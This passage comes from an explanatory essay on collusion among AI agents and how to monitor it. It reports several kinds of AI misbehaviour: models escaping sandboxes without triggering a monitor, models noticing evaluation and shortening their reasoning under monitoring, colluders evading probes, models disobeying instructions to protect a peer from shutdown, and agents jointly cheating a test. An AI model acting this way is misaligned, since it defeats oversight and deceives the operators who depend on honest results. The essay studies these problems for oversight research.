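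Their monitor records each exchanged state and links it to the receiver's next action. It first checks whether the state is unusual compared with innocent exchanges. It then tests whether the state pushed the receiver towards a harmful action, by comparing the action with the one taken in a matched run where the state was blocked or replaced. A third step looks for internal features that innocent exchanges rarely contain, mainly to help people interpret an alarm. The steps that need training use only innocent exchanges, so the monitor doesn't depend on a list of known codes.

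The researchers tested it in auctions where some bidders had instructions to keep bids low. The AUROC averaged 0.993 when both agents ran models from the same family, and 0.854 when the families differed and a converter translated the states. With 25 to 100 bidders, all from one family, the AUROC ranged from 0.917 to 1.000. The largest market required at most 20 checks, although its 100 bidders can form 9,900 sender-receiver pairs.

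That saving depends on knowing which pairs exchange states, which a fixed schedule determined in the experiment. The researchers tested only one code, which they had prepared, and instructed the receiver to look for a private signal. In the tests with 25 to 100 bidders, comparison with a matched run was enough by itself to reach an AUROC of 1.000 in every setting, although the smallest setting had only two groups of exchanges to judge. Outside a laboratory, a platform may have no matched run.

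### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought can state its plan in plain language before it acts. METR used chains of thought to learn why agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI already monitors them for cheating and other misconduct in its reasoning models and internal agents. Private notes can be as revealing. In Denamganaï's market, the partner's notes mentioned the code in all 40 coded decisions sampled in the first experiment, so anyone who could read the notes could have detected the code without the replay.

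Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. It works best if a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem and cannot easily leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines both conditions. Models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

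The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its tests of new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

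A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Many of the decisions that collusion requires are much easier than these problems. For example, an agent that knows it is another bidder's turn to win a contract can bid high without any written reasoning.

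Newer models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

If the chain of thought becomes uninformative, a monitor has to rely on actions. AISI tested such a monitor by having models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

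### Agents that suspect a test

In another test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Such remarks don't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but they make behaving well in a test weaker evidence that the model will behave well in use.

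OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. The Stack quotes the company's description of Astra's chains of thought as shorter and often missing the evidence a monitor needs. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, who wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now."

Probes offer only partial protection against this problem. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was examining their messages and internal states, the monitor caught 71 per cent of attempts, down from 87 per cent. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, it caught 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but agents trained to evade a probe might be harder to catch than agents only asked to do so.

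AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. A model that is penalised for writing an incriminating sentence might learn to leave out the sentence while continuing the behaviour.

### Access when agents have different owners

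A developer that runs all the agents can use all these methods, but in a market where each company brings its own agent, the access the methods require is split among the companies.

| Method | What the watcher needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Internal activity of every agent it checks | Whoever runs each model |
| Partner-outsider replay | The partner's full prompt and a way to rerun its model | The partner's operator |
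| Monitoring exchanged states | The states, linked actions and matched runs | A platform that carries the states and can rerun the agents |
| Reading chains of thought | The agent's original reasoning | Whoever runs the model |

A company that rents a closed model usually cannot use a probe, because it receives only the model's output. It can still replay its own agent's prompts, so the partner-outsider test is the most practical of the four for such a company. Without seeing any of a supplier's private information, the company could check whether its purchasing agent responds to a code in the supplier's messages. But a company that profits from the collusion has little reason to run the test, so an outside authority would need the right to demand the logs.

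A platform may also host some agents and connect to others it cannot inspect. Kaur and colleagues simulated this by giving the platform internal access to only some of the cartel's bidders and adding an instruction to the rest to bid independently. With instructions alone, the share of very low bids from the cartel fell by 2 percentage points. It fell by 16 points with access to a quarter of the bidders, 28 with access to half and 39 with access to three-quarters. Full access lowered it by 47 points, but the platform did this by substituting decisions from matched innocent runs, and a real market would rarely have such runs.

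## How copies of one model differ from human conspirators

The prisoners in Hanoi had to teach one another a code, while instances of one AI model share their weights from the start. Human cases may therefore understate how easily these instances can coordinate. The instances may also have different reasons to coordinate than the prisoners did.

### Making the same choice without contact

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of focal points in 1960. Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random picks would match once in 100 attempts on average, but people do better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

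In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from earlier human experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered five prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. When people tried to match a partner, two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time, usually money. The models matched 54 per cent of the time and most often chose chocolate. When simply told to pick a prize, people matched only 29 per cent of the time and the models 56 per cent.

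On this question, people matched because they thought about each other, while the models matched about as often whether or not they were trying to. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which fails if the partner sees the options in a different order.

Instances can match without any such reasoning. If a model gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and three others 10 per cent each, two instances match with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. But a code needs many matches. If two agents independently assign a sign to each of 26 letters and each assignment has a 90 per cent chance of matching, the whole code matches only 6 per cent of the time (0.9^26). A full match is more likely if one obvious convention settles every letter at once, as alphabetical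 order did for the Russian prisoners. However, a monitor that runs the same model is likely to identify the same convention.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

Large groups of agents can also settle on one of two meaningless options without being told to agree, as Öz (2026) reported in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The article covers a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, an earlier version of which is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). In the study, each agent started with a random option. One at a time, agents then saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and earned nothing by agreeing.

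These agents could see the majority, so the experiment did not test convergence without contact. It measured how strongly a model follows the others. Let m be option A's lead as a share of the group. The chance that an agent chooses A is then roughly

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where β is the model's "majority force". If 60 of 100 agents favour A, m is 0.2. When β is 3, the next agent chooses A 77 per cent of the time, so the lead tends to grow. When β is 0.5, it chooses A 55 per cent of the time and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is a β of 1, but complete agreement among 1,000 agents requires about 3.5.

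For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could reliably agree up to a size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The earlier version of the paper used only one simulation to measure how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree.

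*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to the difficulty of spotting a slim majority when reading a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline on simple counting tasks as the lists grew, so this explanation is open to dispute. If it is right, agents given the totals might agree in groups of any size.

Agreement is harder when agents see only part of the group. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents saw only their neighbours in a network. ChatGPT agents followed the local majority well, but in one network they reached full agreement in only 18 of 30 runs. Private messages made full agreement even less likely. An operator can therefore hinder agreement by limiting what each agent sees.

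### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with a common origin can also influence each other through training, in a way that has no close human equivalent. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a student model on them. The student then named cats as its favourite animal much more often than before. They called this subliminal learning and found it mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

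The proposed explanation is that a teacher model trained to favor cats has slightly different weights from the original model, and this difference affects everything it writes, including numbers. Training a student on those numbers tends to push its weights in the same direction if it started from the original model's weights. If the student started from unrelated weights, the same numbers push them in a direction that may have nothing to do with cats.

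*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much common origin matters in small models. The table shows the share of students that ended with a stronger preference than every untreated control, and the median rise among those students.

| Student's relation to the teacher | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
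| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other studies also found weaker transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a Gemma student came to identify itself as GPT after training on data from a Qwen teacher that did the same, although the data never mentioned GPT. The paper warns against relying on different model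 families as a safeguard.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one of their tests, a student model named wolves in 50 per cent of answers when its standard opening instruction was present and in 13 per cent without it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did get transfer that way, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

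Agents that only exchange messages do not change each other's weights, so they cannot use subliminal learning to communicate while they work. Subliminal learning matters more when a developer trains a monitor on text from the model it will watch, because the monitor could pick up a trait that nobody would find by reading the text.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Even without such training, a monitor may miss the mistakes of a related model. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 per cent of guilty cases. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of guilty cases get past both. But if the second misses three-quarters of the cases that the first misses, 15 per cent get past both, so adding the second monitor lowers the miss rate only from 20 to 15 per cent.

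*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the errors of the two kinds were correlated too. A monitor bought from a different company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

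A third result, from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), is that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. This result is weaker than it looks, because part of the correlation reflects how hard the questions were to predict. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to nearly everything would also have highly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

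Models can also be lenient judges of their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate their actions both in the conversation where they took them and in a fresh one. When models judged whether their own computer code worked, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when they rated the code in the same reply that contained it. In another test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions in the original conversation as in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them.

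This bias came mainly from the action's place in the model's own side of the conversation. It was weak or absent for actions that another model had generated, and just telling a model that it had written the code did not produce it. An operator can therefore avoid much of the bias by having a fresh instance check the action. That would not remove the shared blind spots or a preference for a related model's style. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges can favour the output of related models.

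Khullar and colleagues note that a biased monitor's leniency toward an agent has the same result as collusion between them, although it probably has a different cause. A prison governor could replace a guard who took a bribe, but replacing a biased monitor with another instance of the same model would leave the bias in place.

### Whether copies have a reason to trust each other

Human conspirators fear punishment and each other, which is why leniency can break up a cartel. An agent that expects its partner to think as it does has less reason to fear betrayal. In the earlier example of the race to confess, each side loses 20 if both stay silent and 50 if both confess, and a side that stays silent while its partner confesses loses 100. Suppose an agent expects its partner to make the same choice with probability b and otherwise to confess. The agent then loses 20b + 100(1 − b) on average if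 it stays silent and 50 if it confesses, so silence is better when b exceeds 0.625.

Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right, but a watcher needs to know which one the models follow.

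In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Eight almost always betrayed the other player when there was no mention of similarity. The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar the players were. Six models always betrayed at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, having switched by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 7 of 10 trials at 80 per cent but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

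The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff, so this cooperation does not require the affection that relatives feel for each other. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players. If each partner independently has a 95 per cent chance of making the same choice, all 19 partners in a group of 20 will do so only 38 per cent of the time (0.95^19). Instances of one model might do better, because whatever changed one instance's choice could change all of their choices.

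Models judged themselves highly similar to others after reading the others' reasoning, and some responded even to scores that were random noise. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves changed how much they contributed to a shared pool. An agent may therefore act on a mistaken belief that it is similar to another agent.

Self-interest explains the behaviour in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* less well. Eight models from several developers disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, up to 99 per cent of the time in some conditions. Nobody had asked them to protect it, and they were given only information about their past interactions with it. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less strongly. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying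 human behaviour, avoiding harm to others or showing something like "AI solidarity".

Those explanations predict different behavior. A model that copies human stories of loyalty may protect a peer only when the situation resembles such a story, while a model that shares a stable aim with its peers should also act on that aim in ordinary work. The Claude models disclosed a teammate's cheating in about nine out of ten reports, so loyalty is not universal, although their teammate did not face shutdown.

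### Drexler's and Dai's opposing forecasts

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that operators can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. He says collusion is easier when systems are similar and communicate freely, and when they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, as in stable cartels. He would have operators create the opposite conditions by having different systems propose plans, having others compete to find faults in them, and giving each system only the information it needs.

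Drexler's plan works because a single honest critic can expose a deception, but it depends on real diversity among the critics. If each of ten critics has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the deception, and they act independently, all ten stay silent only 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). If they are ten instances of one model that all speak up or all stay silent together, the chance of silence is 80 per cent. Drexler also points out that operators have ordinary reasons to use varied critics, since they improve the answers.

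The computer engineer Wei Dai expects AI systems to coordinate far more easily than people do. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must bargain, enforce contracts and cope with hidden information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must control managers who have interests of their own. Two AI systems could instead create a third that pursues their combined goals. It would have no separate interests, and neither of the original systems would have to trust the other to keep a promise.

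In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concluded that AI systems that could merge would not need human laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on those laws for protection. Dai also concluded that a system that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put safer systems at a disadvantage. Very capable systems might also predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate without messages, in which case keeping them apart would achieve little.

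One objection is that systems with different goals have no special reason to side with each other against people, who may have more to offer. Merging also requires each system to verify what the other wants, which researchers cannot yet do reliably, even with full access to a model's weights.

Several recent results support Drexler's view, at least for current models. In the work chats that Kaushik and colleagues studied, secret partners found each other less often in larger groups. Similarity produced much less cooperation among several players than between two, and agents that saw only their neighbours often failed to agree. The peer-preservation results support Dai's view, because models protected peers without bargaining or being promised anything in return. The finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes also supports Dai, because it suggests that they have less of the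 diversity Drexler relies on. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic evaluations in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

The incident with OpenAI's message boards does not settle the matter. The agents were similar, had the same kind of task and could write to a shared server, so they met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. The incident is evidence that a developer can create those conditions even when it means to keep agents apart. No experiment has yet tested the kind of merger Dai describes.

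### When help becomes collusion

Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents on OpenAI's July board helped each other cheat. One could object that "collusion" is too strong a word, since it suggests a plot against the operator and most of the agents were trying to pass a test. A developer who looks for a plot may overlook a simpler cause, such as a test with impossible tasks or training that rewards shortcuts.

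The word "collusion" still fits what OpenAI's agents did, because they broke the rules of the test together and the operator had an interest in an honest result. Similarly, students who secretly share answers in an exam are colluding even if they wish the examiner no harm, and the examiner learns less about what each of them can do. The word fits the 1,000 agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment much less well, because they broke no rule and harmed nobody by agreeing. It doesn't fit a monitor that overlooks its own mistakes, because the monitor has failed at its job without coordinating with anyone.

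None of this establishes that the agents on the board shared an aim beyond the test. Better evidence would be help that leaves the helper worse off and cannot improve its own result. Some agents gave up their remaining budget for the group, but only after others had argued that these agents had no score left to lose. Researchers could replay such a decision without the other agents' appeals to see whether the agent still volunteers.

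If colluding agents are only repeating a habit that training rewarded, threats and offers of immunity will do little, and the operator has to change the training.
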